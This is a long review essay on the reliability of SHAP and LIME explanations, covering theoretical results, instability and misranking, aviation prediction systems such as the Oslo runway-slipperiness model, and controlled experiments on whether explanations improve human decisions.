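The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, all the tested methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change in the inputs, the gradient is reliable. For larger changes, the user can run the model again with different inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs, and calculate how many runs would reveal whether a 5 percent change in ten factors can move the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 runs would detect such sensitivity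 more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms, while the same formula gives five runs for a single factor.

A single run of the model is enough to show how one particular change, such as clearing the snow, would affect the estimate. A screen that lets the operator edit the snow depth and see the new estimate would show this better than an attribution does.

A program can also search for the smallest change that would alter the prediction. *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making* (Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues, 2021) uses a logic solver to do this for a ten-tree model that classifies breast tumours. Very small changes to some factors that LIME and SHAP ranked as highly important were enough to flip the diagnosis. Morales and colleagues suggest that a doctor might then repeat the laboratory test. Attributions do not measure how small a change would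 flip the prediction, so they would not alert the doctor to this risk.

### Irrelevant factors with high Shapley values

Another criticism concerns the ranking of factors. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) compare Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. The definition uses sets of factors whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other factors take, and from which no factor can be removed without losing that guarantee. A factor is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

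The two measures can conflict even with two yes-or-no factors. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with these outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ = 0** | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| **x₁ = 1** | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both factors are now 1, so the output is 1. As long as x₁ stays at 1, x₂ cannot change the output, which makes x₁ relevant and x₂ irrelevant. The Shapley rule gives the opposite ranking. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Learning x₁ first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning x₂ first raises it to 1.25, and x₁ then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and loss cancel, so x₁ gets zero and x₂ gets 0.25, and an explanation would list only x₂, the factor that cannot change the prediction.

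Marques-Silva and Huang measured how often attributions rank an irrelevant factor above a relevant one. They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions that turn four yes-or-no factors into a yes-or-no answer. In 61.7 percent of the functions, this happened for at least one input. It happened in about 10 percent of the 1,048,544 individual predictions, and an irrelevant factor ranked above every other factor in only 0.16 percent. These figures count every function equally, but trained models are more likely to compute some functions than others, so the figures do not predict how often the problem would occur in a working system.

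*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the misranking also occurs in yes-or-no functions with more factors. A later paper by the critics, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), acknowledges two objections to the early examples, that they might be rare cases and that they treated class labels as numbers. Létoffé and colleagues have since described misleading scores for models whose inputs are continuous and whose output changes without jumps, which answers the objection about labels.

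Chen and colleagues' reply to earlier critics of SHAP also applies here, because SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. The Shapley rule accounts for the gap between this output and the average, and x₂ does affect the average when x₁ is unknown. Logical relevance concerns what could change the current output. On this view, SHAP's calculation is correct. But this defence also implies that a user should not read the list as a set of things that could change the prediction, which is how an operator looking for a remedy is likely to read it.

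Another defence of SHAP is that it is useful. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who credit it with contributing to discoveries published in leading scientific journals, and they respond that popularity cannot establish rigour. Those discoveries are some evidence that attributions can suggest good hypotheses, but a controller with two aircraft converging cannot test a hypothesis before relying on it, as scientists can.

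*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to the average predictions that SHAP feeds into Shapley's rule. The proposed correction keeps the rule but gives a combination of factors the value 1 if holding them fixed guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. In the two-factor example, x₁ alone guarantees the output and x₂ alone does not, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

The correction has drawbacks for a system that reports probabilities. The designer must decide how much an estimate can change and still count as the same prediction. The corrected scores are never negative, so they no longer show whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. For complicated models, the critics' software, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so an input outside the sample could still violate it.

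### Disagreement and instability

Two methods may rank different factors highest when explaining the same prediction. Létoffé and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked factors from SHAP and nuSHAP for 50 predictions on each of ten datasets and 20 predictions on images of handwritten digits. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top ranks. Average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, between 0.3 and 0.4 on census data, and 0.00 on the digits.

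They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, but the results are more varied than that. Even unrelated rankings would overlap considerably on the iris data, which have only four factors, but much less on the digits, which have hundreds of pixels each. The comparison shows that a user of one tool may see quite different reasons from a user of the other, but not which tool is better, since each defines importance differently.

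LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction, because it builds each one from randomly altered copies of the input. Suppose, as a simplification, that each copy keeps or drops every word with equal chance, all copies count equally, and the model's outputs scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of *s*. With *n* copies, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2*s*/√*n*. If *s* is 0.1 and two words have true coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04, LIME will rank them in the wrong order in about 36 percent of runs with 100 copies and 0.6 percent of runs with 5,000.

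More computing time therefore removes this kind of instability, while fixing the random seed only hides it. *Bridging the Gap* (Amin, 2026), a thesis on monitoring industrial equipment, includes a case in which LIME produced different explanations for the same gas turbine reading. Tree SHAP avoids this problem by calculating attributions exactly.

Nearly identical inputs can also receive different explanations. Morales and colleagues cite simulations from 2018 in which LIME's explanations varied greatly between two very close points, and they consider both LIME and SHAP too brittle for safety-critical use. Some of this variation may be faithful to the model, though. If a tree splits on whether snow is deeper than 5 mm, readings of 4.9 and 5.1 mm take different branches, and an accurate explanation should change too. The cause makes little difference to an operator who sees the reasons change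 when the runway has not.

Retraining is a harder problem because it can change a model's explanations even when the model still performs well. *Signal or noise?* examines neural networks that interpret electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The networks learned the same task from the same data, starting from different random seeds, and all performed well. Yet when the networks' maps of which parts of a recording mattered were compared, their average correlation was only 0.52. Even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter, the correlation was 0.57.

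Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some instability of this kind is unavoidable in global rankings, which order factors by their importance across many predictions. When two factors are closely correlated and equally informative, training can produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change when retraining reverses the order. Engineers can keep it stable only by treating the two factors as tied, which means giving up a complete ranking.

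The effect can be large in gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes Oslo's XGBoost. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so whichever of two correlated factors the first tree happens to use receives most of the importance. In an idealised version of the method, that factor's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.7 the ratio is about 2, and at 0.9 it is more than 5. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. In their example of a credit model, income and the ratio of debt to income could each rank first in about half of all retrainings.

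The proposed remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models, which reduces reversals to below 1 percent and shows interchangeable factors as tied. If a bank did this but scored applicants with only one of the models, its reasons would describe the group of models and might not fit the one used for the decision. The bank could avoid this mismatch by averaging the models' predictions too.

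All these errors can arise when everyone involved is honest, but a designer can also deliberately make attributions misrepresent a model.

The proofs rule out guarantees, which matters most when nobody can check an explanation before acting on it. But the user in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem knows only the attributions and must be right about every possible model. An airport operator also knows that more snow rarely makes a runway safer, and so would be suspicious of Model B. The students in the husky experiment likewise needed no guarantee to see that snow was a poor reason to call an animal a wolf. Experiments would have to test whether trained people can use imperfect attributions in this way, and whether they catch more errors than they accept.

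## Aviation risk predictors that show their reasons

Engineers have built several aviation systems that display reasons beside each prediction. Their studies measure how well the systems predict, but none reports a trial in which operators used the explanations. The studies are therefore best read as case reports, which can show what a design displays, which inputs the model relies on and what could go wrong, but not whether the reasons raise trust, help operators judge when to trust a prediction or improve decisions.

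### The Oslo runway system

Midtfjord and colleagues built their system from 200,508 landings by Boeing 737s at Oslo Airport over ten winters, from 2009/2010 to 2018/2019. The inputs were minute-by-minute weather measurements and runway inspectors' reports of snow, ice, sanding and de-icing. Inspectors issue these reports at least once a day and whenever conditions change significantly.

The researchers used the aircraft's recordings to decide which landings had been slippery. The recordings show how much grip the runway offers only if the pilot brakes hard enough to use all of it. The researchers called a landing slippery if braking reached that limit for at least three consecutive seconds and the friction coefficient, a measure of grip, was 0.15 or less. A coefficient that low corresponds to "medium" braking or worse on the international scale. By this definition, 5,163 landings (2.57 percent)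 were slippery.

One model estimates the chance that a landing will be slippery. A second, trained only on the 7,452 landings that reached the limit of grip, estimates how slippery it will be. The table compares the first model with the inspectors' reports and with two older systems that use rules written by engineers. Sensitivity is the share of slippery landings for which a method gave a warning, and specificity is the share of the other landings for which it gave none.

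| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Warnings that the landing confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning model | 0.918 | 0.852 | 14% |
| Inspectors' reports | 0.776 | 0.894 | 16% |
| Sum of seven factors | 0.756 | 0.760 | 8% |
| Weather scenarios | 0.818 | 0.596 | 5% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. The model gave 4,740 correct warnings and 28,863 false ones, so about one warning in seven was correct. Compared with the inspectors' reports, it detected 734 more slippery landings and gave 8,184 more false warnings, or about 11 for each additional slippery landing detected. An airport that wanted fewer false warnings could raise the probability at which the system warns. The model's specificity was 0.94 when the threshold was set to detect only as many slippery landings as the inspectors did, and about one warning in four would then be correct.

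Many of these warnings may not have been false. Only 2,289 of the landings counted as non-slippery reached the limit of grip and so showed that the runway was good. In the other 193,056, the pilot never fully tested the surface. At least 92 percent of the false warnings therefore concern landings for which nobody knows how slippery the runway was. Midtfjord and colleagues accept that several of these runways were probably slippery, but add that they cannot have been dangerously slippery for the landing in question, since the aircraft did not need all the available grip.

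Two details may make the model look better than it is. An inspector's report could be hours old when an aircraft landed, while the weather data were current, so the comparison does not show that the model would beat an inspector checking the runway at that moment. The researchers tested the model on landings it had not learned from, but they do not say whether they kept landings from the same night together when they divided the data. If they did not, the model may have learned from a landing minutes before one it was tested on.

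The proposed screen shows the verdict, its probability, an estimate of braking quality and any dangerous weather scenario that applies. It then lists reasons in words, drawn from the ten inputs with the largest SHAP values, with at most five reasons for slipperiness and five against. The published example is from the west runway at 22:23 on 8 February 2018. The reasons for slipperiness include 8 mm of dry snow on ice, an air temperature near zero and poor visibility. The reasons against include a low dew point and the use of the west runway, which was generally less slippery than the east one.

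Ten inputs can represent fewer than ten facts because the model stores each type of runway covering as a separate yes-or-no input. In the example, the snow counted twice, once as dry snow on ice and once as the absence of a wet surface.

The system uses one model to determine whether to warn and a second to estimate how slippery the runway is, and the screen explains only one of them at a time. When the system predicts good conditions, the screen shows the reasons for the first model's output. When it predicts slippery conditions, the screen shows the reasons for the second's. Midtfjord and colleagues chose this so that each explanation would come from the model with the most relevant training. But an operator who asks why a warning appeared will see the reasons for the slipperiness estimate instead. The same factor can also have opposite effects in the two models. Stronger wind along the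 runway raised the chance of a warning in the first model but raised the predicted grip in the second.

### Could reasons help to sort the warnings?

If landings confirm only one warning in seven, an operator needs a way to decide which warnings justify a sweeping crew or a closed runway. Seeing the reasons for a warning could help when the operator has information that the model lacks. A warning may rest on 8 mm of snow from the last runway report, and the operator may know that a crew has swept since. Another may rest on a temperature that no other sensor supports, so the operator can send a technician to check the sensor. Crosswind can also contribute to a warning, because it makes an aircraft harder to steer and leaves less grip for braking. Sweeping won't help with crosswind, but the operator can tell the pilots about it.

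The list adds little for an operator without outside knowledge of this kind. The model has already used every listed factor to estimate the probability, so an operator who only reweighs them is unlikely to do better. False warnings also come with plausible winter reasons, so a list that mentions snow, ice and a temperature near zero could persuade an operator to accept a warning that should have been checked.

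Midtfjord and colleagues report no trial with airport operators, so the size of either effect is unknown. They support the model's accuracy with data from 200,508 landings, but support the explanations only with an argument about trust.

### The sand problem

The Oslo model treats sand as a sign of danger, probably because crews spread it only on slippery runways. Midtfjord and colleagues noticed this pattern when they plotted SHAP values across a whole set of test landings.

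An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nights are icy and crews sand the runway on 80 of those 100. On an icy night, the chance of a slippery runway is 60 percent without sand and 40 percent with it. On the other 900 nights, crews spread no sand and the chance is 2 percent. The runway will then be slippery on 32 of the 80 sanded nights (40 percent) but on only 30 of the 920 unsanded nights (3 percent). A model with imperfect data on ice will associate sand with danger, even though sand cut the risk by a third on the nights when crews used it.

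The Oslo model's inputs include the type of snow or ice the inspectors reported. But the decision to sand probably also reflects how slippery the runway seemed to the people standing on it, which the snow and ice codes do not record.

Midtfjord and colleagues also suggest that their result might mean sanding does not always help, since sand can make it difficult to reach the highest levels of friction. The attribution is not enough to determine which explanation is right. To find out, an airport would have to compare sanded and unsanded surfaces under the same conditions, ideally by choosing at random which to sand when it is safe to do so.

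Other factors in the model have the same flaw but are unlikely to mislead anyone. A wet or damp runway lowered the predicted risk because water usually means there is no snow or ice, but no operator would wet a frozen runway to make it safer. Sand is more likely to mislead because its true effect is uncertain enough that an operator could take the attribution as advice.

This weakens the case for using the display to choose maintenance. The same risk arises whenever designers turn a predictive model into advice. *Business Inferences and Risk Modeling with Machine Learning* (2023) presents a model that predicts aircraft damage with 85 percent accuracy. The paper derives recommendations for airports, airlines and flight schools by simulating combinations of flight type, aircraft type and pilot expertise. If the most experienced pilots tend to take the most difficult flights, such a model could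 associate experience with damage.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Midtfjord and colleagues also trained their models without the runway reports, which cover snow depth, ice and sand, to see whether the system could work without human assessments. Accuracy hardly changed. The first model's sensitivity fell from 0.918 to 0.916 and its specificity from 0.852 to 0.850, while the second model's average error grew from 0.540 to 0.545 of a step on the braking scale. Both models now relied more on runway temperature and on how much snow and rain had fallen, apparently because these indicate what is lying on the runway.

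On a night like the one in the published example, the first version would cite 8 mm of dry snow on ice, and the second might cite the snowfall of the past 24 hours. Each list of reasons could describe its own model correctly, but the operator would check the inspectors' report after reading the first and the precipitation gauge after reading the second. The second list would also not include sand. An operator should therefore not treat either list as the definitive account of why the runway is slippery.

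The two versions could have nearly equal averages and yet disagree on some landings, and Midtfjord and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Still, if several sets of inputs predict equally well, a designer can choose the set that operators are best able to check, and can leave out an input, such as sand, that operators could dangerously misread.

### Models that people can read directly

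In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is probably simple enough for a person to read, such as a short list of if-then rules or a scorecard that adds up a few points. She argues that designers should look for that model and use it, so that nobody needs a separate explanation.

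Rudin gives several reasons for preferring such models. A separate explanation cannot match a complicated model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user does not know which. When something looks odd, the user also has to check both the model and the explanation.

She disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based mainly on age and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts. Weather readings and runway reports also fit into tables with clear columns, so her argument should apply to Oslo.

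The number of good models makes it likely, but not certain, that one of them is simple, and finding that one can take considerable skill and computing time. A readable model also would not remove the sand problem, because an operator could misread a scorecard's point for sand just as easily as a SHAP value. The advantage is that engineers reviewing the scorecard could see the odd point before anyone used it.

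The Oslo study includes two alternatives with readable rules, both used at 16 Norwegian airports as parts of one runway information system. The first scores the type of snow, ice or water on the runway from 1 to 5, then adjusts that score by up to two points for each of six other factors (coverage, depth, runway temperature, humidity, chemicals and sand). The second checks for eight dangerous weather scenarios. Its snow scenario, for instance, requires snow, sleet or drifting snow at some point in the past four hours. Throughout that time, the air must be between −8 and +2 °C, the runway at or below freezing and the humidity at least 85 percent.

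An operator could check either the sum of seven factors or the scenarios with pencil and paper, but both did much worse than the machine learning model. The sum missed 1,258 slippery landings and the scenarios missed 940, while the model missed 423. The scenarios also gave 78,894 false warnings.

These results are weak evidence for or against Rudin's claim, because engineers wrote both sets of rules from expert knowledge, while the machine learning model was fitted to about 180,000 landings at the same airport in each round of testing. The older systems also had other purposes. One rates braking on a scale and the other raises alarms, and their designers meant them to complement each other. The researchers dropped one rule from the sum because they lacked reliable data on how much of the runway was covered.

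The machine learning model also used wind data. Wind affects how hard a pilot has to brake, and therefore whether a landing can count as slippery, but it does not change the runway's grip, so some of the model's advantage may come from predicting the braking rather than the grip. A fair test would train a scorecard or a small decision tree on the same landings and inputs, but Midtfjord and colleagues do not report one.

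A comparison for emergency landings comes closer, because its readable model learned from the same data as the other models. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) concerns a system that the German Aerospace Center is developing to help pilots choose an alternate airport. In an earlier survey, 46 participants ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios, using seven factors such as remaining fuel, crosswind and spare runway length.

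The most readable model consisted of rules that set a lower and an upper limit for each input. It chose the right airport in 78.3 percent of test cases, compared with 82.2 percent for a neural network. A third model replaced the limits with ellipsoids, which are stretched and tilted regions that can follow combinations of inputs, and reached 86.3 percent.

Quintero Guzman and colleagues conclude that the ellipsoids best balance accuracy and transparency, but also describe them as difficult to interpret. The system has 21 inputs, seven for each airport, so a rule that sets a lower and an upper limit on each input needs 42 numbers. A freely tilted ellipsoid needs 252, most of which describe how pairs of inputs combine. A pilot could hardly read either in full during an emergency, though an engineer could review the limits in advance.

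The readable model's lower accuracy is only weak evidence against Rudin. The survey contained only 36 airports, and the study's 7,140 scenarios equal the number of ways to choose three airports from 36, so the test scenarios were new combinations of airports that had already appeared in the training data. The "right" answers came from a formula that scored each airport by its distance, on the seven factors, from the airports that the pilots had ranked. Ellipsoids also work by measuring distance, so the formula may have favoured them over rules with limits.

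Accuracy here mostly means agreement with that formula, since pilots had judged only the original 12 scenarios. Quintero Guzman and colleagues leave trials with pilots to future work, so we don't yet know whether pilots would understand the simpler rules better or catch more errors with them.

### When a system should show its reasons

*Explanation of Machine-Learning Solutions in Air-Traffic Management* (Xie, Pongsakornsathien and colleagues, 2021) proposes an interface for air traffic controllers, who cannot study ten reasons every few minutes while watching traffic. A model estimates the risk of an incident or accident from weather data, and SHAP and LIME explain its estimates. The interface prompts the controller only when the risk rises above a safety threshold, but a detailed mode is available at any time.

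This saves controllers' attention, but it also makes them least likely to look at the reasons when the system has missed a hazard, because a low estimate produces no prompt. The inputs are daily weather figures, including readings from 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., which are better suited to planning a day than to deciding what to do about two converging aircraft. Xie and colleagues present the interface as a concept, and their paper has no section on a trial with controllers.

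### An explanation that does not name its subject

NASA's runway configuration assistant recommends which runways an airport should use for arrivals and departures. In *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model*, Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues applied SHAP to 300 test cases from each of three airports. The tool was right about 82 percent of the time at Charlotte and 80 percent at Dallas/Fort Worth, but only 53 percent at Denver.

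Wind, cloud ceiling and visibility mattered most at the first two airports, as the researchers expected. At Denver the hour of the day also mattered, which they attribute to local practice. This finding gives the developers something to investigate at the airport where the tool performs worst. The results also show that a model can rely on sensible factors, such as wind, and still be wrong almost half the time.

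A controller would get less from the explanations of single recommendations. In the Charlotte example, the controller could see that wind and cloud ceiling helped lower the score of a rejected configuration to 0.182. But Ebensperger and colleagues write that the SHAP software leaves it unclear which configuration this was.

The published procedure for grouping the inputs causes another problem. The model has 24 inputs for the hour and two for the wind. The researchers sort the hour inputs into four six-hour blocks and put the wind inputs in one group. They then average the SHAP values within each group, but the total stays equal to the prediction only if they add the values instead. Averaging halves the wind's share and cuts the share of each block of hours to a sixth.

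This may explain a conflict in the Denver results. SHAP ranked wind first, but a second method, which shuffles the values of one factor at a time and measures the loss of accuracy, ranked the hour first. Ebensperger and colleagues treat the two methods' broadly similar results as confirmation that their SHAP results are accurate. They report no test with controllers, who would have no way to notice the shrunken numbers.

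### Delay forecasts in shadow runs

Airline dispatchers plan a flight's fuel about 90 minutes before departure, and a late flight needs extra fuel to make up time in the air. *Dynamically forecasting airline departure delay probability distributions for individual flights* (Beltman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that forecasts the delay. Its forecasts 90 minutes before departure were off by 8.5 minutes on average, compared with 9.5 for the airline's existing method.

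Two rival models had slightly smaller average errors. The researchers still preferred their own, partly because its predicted range contained the actual delay for 76 percent of flights, compared with 7 and 42 percent for the rivals. Dispatchers can use such a range to judge how far to rely on a forecast, which they can't do with a list of factors.

Dispatchers also get a message that names the main factors and rates their impact as large, moderate or small. The software rates each input by measuring how unusual it is for this flight and multiplying the result by the input's importance across all flights. Beltman and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explain exactly how the model reached its forecast. An unusual input that generally matters will score highly even if it did not affect that flight's forecast. The message does show how a flight compares with others, which dispatchers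 had asked to see.

The researchers tried the system on 15 real flights in two shadow runs, which means that it ran alongside normal operations without controlling them. The forecasts made at 90 minutes missed by an average of 5.7 minutes. The input data did not arrive in real time, so the researchers could score the forecasts only afterwards, and no dispatcher could act on the messages. (Other researchers have tried explanations of predicted take-off delays on controllers.)

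Two of the flights suggest when giving a reason might help. One was carrying an important part, so staff hurried its departure. The system forecast a 29-minute delay because the previous flight was late, but the actual delay was 14 minutes. A dispatcher who saw that reason and knew about the part could have corrected the forecast. Another flight left 32 minutes late after maintenance, as the system had forecast. The model had no maintenance data, but the flight's approved start-up time had already changed. Had the message cited that change, the dispatcher would have learned that someone already expected a delay, but not why.

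### Diagnoses and advice

Researchers can check some explanations without involving operators if they know the true cause. In *Integrating Explainable AI into Two-Tier ML Models*, KN, Perrusquia and colleagues simulated faults in aircraft landing gear, which their model detected with 97.2 percent accuracy. For one overheating, worn pump, SHAP attributed 0.12 of the fault probability to high fluid temperature and 0.08 to low pump speed, which fits the fault. Because the researchers created the faults, they could have counted how often the leading reason matched the true cause, but they describe only a general pattern and this one example. They say the explanations help maintenance engineers but report no test with engineers.

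The most recent of these systems also tells pilots what to do differently. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work, including the Oslo and NASA studies, for explaining risk through the environment and neglecting the pilot's actions. Their system uses a language model to explain hard landings, which have a vertical acceleration of at least 1.5 g at touchdown.

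The system first turns the flight recorder's figures into phrases such as "extremely high", based on how they rank among other flights. It then gives the language model these phrases, notes on what each measurement means, a conventional machine learning model's prediction, and two similar landings, one normal and one abnormal. The language model returns its own prediction, a reason for each abnormal feature, and a description of what would have made the landing normal.

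The researchers used 704 Airbus A320 flights, 282 of which had ended in a hard landing. The best version was right in 81.6 percent of test cases but found only 64 percent of the hard landings. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 141 flights, in which the system found 36 of 56 hard landings and raised six false alarms among 85 normal ones. At those rates, it would raise about 180 correct alarms and 2,700 false ones across the full archive of 37,929 flights. These errors matter less than they would in a warning system, because the recorder already measures the force of the landing and the system's value lies in explaining the cause.

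In the published example, the aircraft took only 2.25 seconds to descend the last 20 feet. The language model inferred that the pilot had started the flare, the nose-up movement just before touchdown, too late and then corrected abruptly. Its recommendation was to "initiate the flare earlier and maintain consistent pitch attitude". An airline could use this in training far more easily than a list of SHAP values.

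Xu and colleagues checked the account against the flight's recorded curves and found that it agreed. But the phrases given to the language model came from the same recordings, so the check mainly shows that the model described its input correctly, not that the late flare caused the hard landing. The system had also classified this flight correctly. If it misclassified a normal landing as hard, the model could produce an equally fluent account of the pilot's supposed error.

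The stated reasons may not be the basis for the prediction either. When the researchers withheld the conventional model's prediction from the language model, accuracy fell from 81.6 to 75.2 percent, so the language model was relying partly on a prediction whose basis it had no information about. Its explanation nevertheless presented the flight data as the reasons. One of the three language models in the study was GPT-3.5, from 2022, and current models may write better explanations, but that would not show that the advice works. Xu and colleagues report no test with pilots or safety analysts. An airline could run one by giving the advice to some of its pilots and comparing their later landings with those of the rest.

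## Controlled experiments on explanations and decisions

To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to compare people who see a prediction and its explanation with people who see only the prediction. A full test also includes people who decide without the system, to measure how much the prediction itself helps. Researchers should also include some wrong predictions and report how well the system performs alone.

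### What a missing group can hide

*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a system that predicts low blood oxygen in patients under general anaesthesia. It shows the risk together with the factors that raise or lower it, such as the patient's weight or the volume of each breath. Five anaesthetists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk. Each saw Prescience's risk and explanation for about half of the cases, and only the patient's data for the rest. The study did not include cases where they saw Prescience's risk without the explanation.

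| Task | Anaesthetists alone | With risk and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation (198 cases) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During it, for the next five minutes (523 cases) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Each score is the chance of rating a case that led to low oxygen as riskier than one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The anaesthetists clearly improved, but the study cannot show that the explanations helped, because no anaesthetist saw the system's risk estimate without them. An anaesthetist who ignored the explanations and copied the estimate would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, higher than the assisted anaesthetists did. The estimate alone could therefore account for the whole gain. Lundberg and colleagues also note that when anaesthetists departed from the estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

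The researchers published the study in 2018 and projected that the risk and explanation together could help American anaesthetists anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year, assuming that they now anticipate 15 percent. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, report that explainable prediction models remain largely unused at the bedside and that the field has no standard way to evaluate their explanations.

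*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers acknowledge that they used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the advice more often will look like an improvement.

A further comparison, between real and false explanations, can show whether an explanation's content matters or merely its presence. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, doctors chose an insulin dose on their own, then with the AI's dose, then with that dose and a false explanation. The researchers made these explanations by shuffling the factors and their contributions, and did not tell the doctors they were false. If doctors find shuffled explanations as persuasive as real ones, they are not checking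 them.

Many researchers do not test explanations on users. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 274 papers on healthcare applications. They excluded 84 for having no user study and another 39 for not evaluating the explanation.

### Experiments that found little or no benefit

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed them, including the anaesthetist study, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that none had shown a person and an AI together outperforming the AI alone. Because people could have improved simply by deferring to a better AI, the researchers designed tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good and each could correct the other.

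The experiment included 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. About 100 people worked on each version of each task. For most of the reviews, LIME generated the explanations by highlighting influential words. For the test questions, a researcher wrote short arguments based on a test preparation book.

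On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 percent of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. When the words supporting the AI's answer were also highlighted, accuracy was 88 percent, a difference well within chance. In the other tasks too, people gained from the AI but not measurably from its explanations.

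On the beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which can't be seen in the averages. On the book reviews, accuracy on the AI's mistakes rose by about 5 percent instead. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious, so participants may have learned to discount the AI.

A little algebra shows how the average can hide a dangerous change. Suppose that a choice has two options and the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. If people accept a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones, their accuracy is

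*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

At *p* = 0.84, each extra point of *a* adds 0.84 points of accuracy, and each extra point of *b* subtracts 0.16. An explanation could therefore raise average accuracy slightly even if it increased acceptance of wrong advice by five points for every one-point increase in acceptance of right advice. That would be a bad trade if the wrong advice were "this runway is safe".

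The AI's confidence score was also a hard baseline for explanations to improve on. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 that it was most confident about, but on only 18 of the other 25, so participants could use the score alone to decide which answers to check more closely. Bansal and colleagues tried to combine confidence and explanations by adding arguments for the other answer when the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed less with its uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

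Among people judging beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw explanations of this kind written by an expert called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. But the expert's explanations did not make people's judgments significantly more accurate.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Some participants could see the model's formula, including the amount it added for each bathroom and square foot, while others saw only its prediction. Both groups received the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

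The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. In one case, participants estimated the price of an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overestimated the price because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula had the information to spot this mistake, yet their estimates were closer to the model's price than those of people who could not see it. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States.

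For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made the best estimates. People who saw only the model's prediction did worse, and people who also saw its formula did worse still. Those who saw a formula with just two factors were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but understanding the model did not help them catch its errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people who had seen it in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a message flagging the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

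Between April 2022 and January 2023, researchers ran a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Each worked on two cases without AI and six with it, three of which used a deliberately biased model. The researchers showed 231 participants only the model's predictions and gave the other 226 an image-based explanation as well.

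Clinicians working alone were right 73.0 percent of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of that loss, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would fall well short of offsetting the 11.3-point loss.

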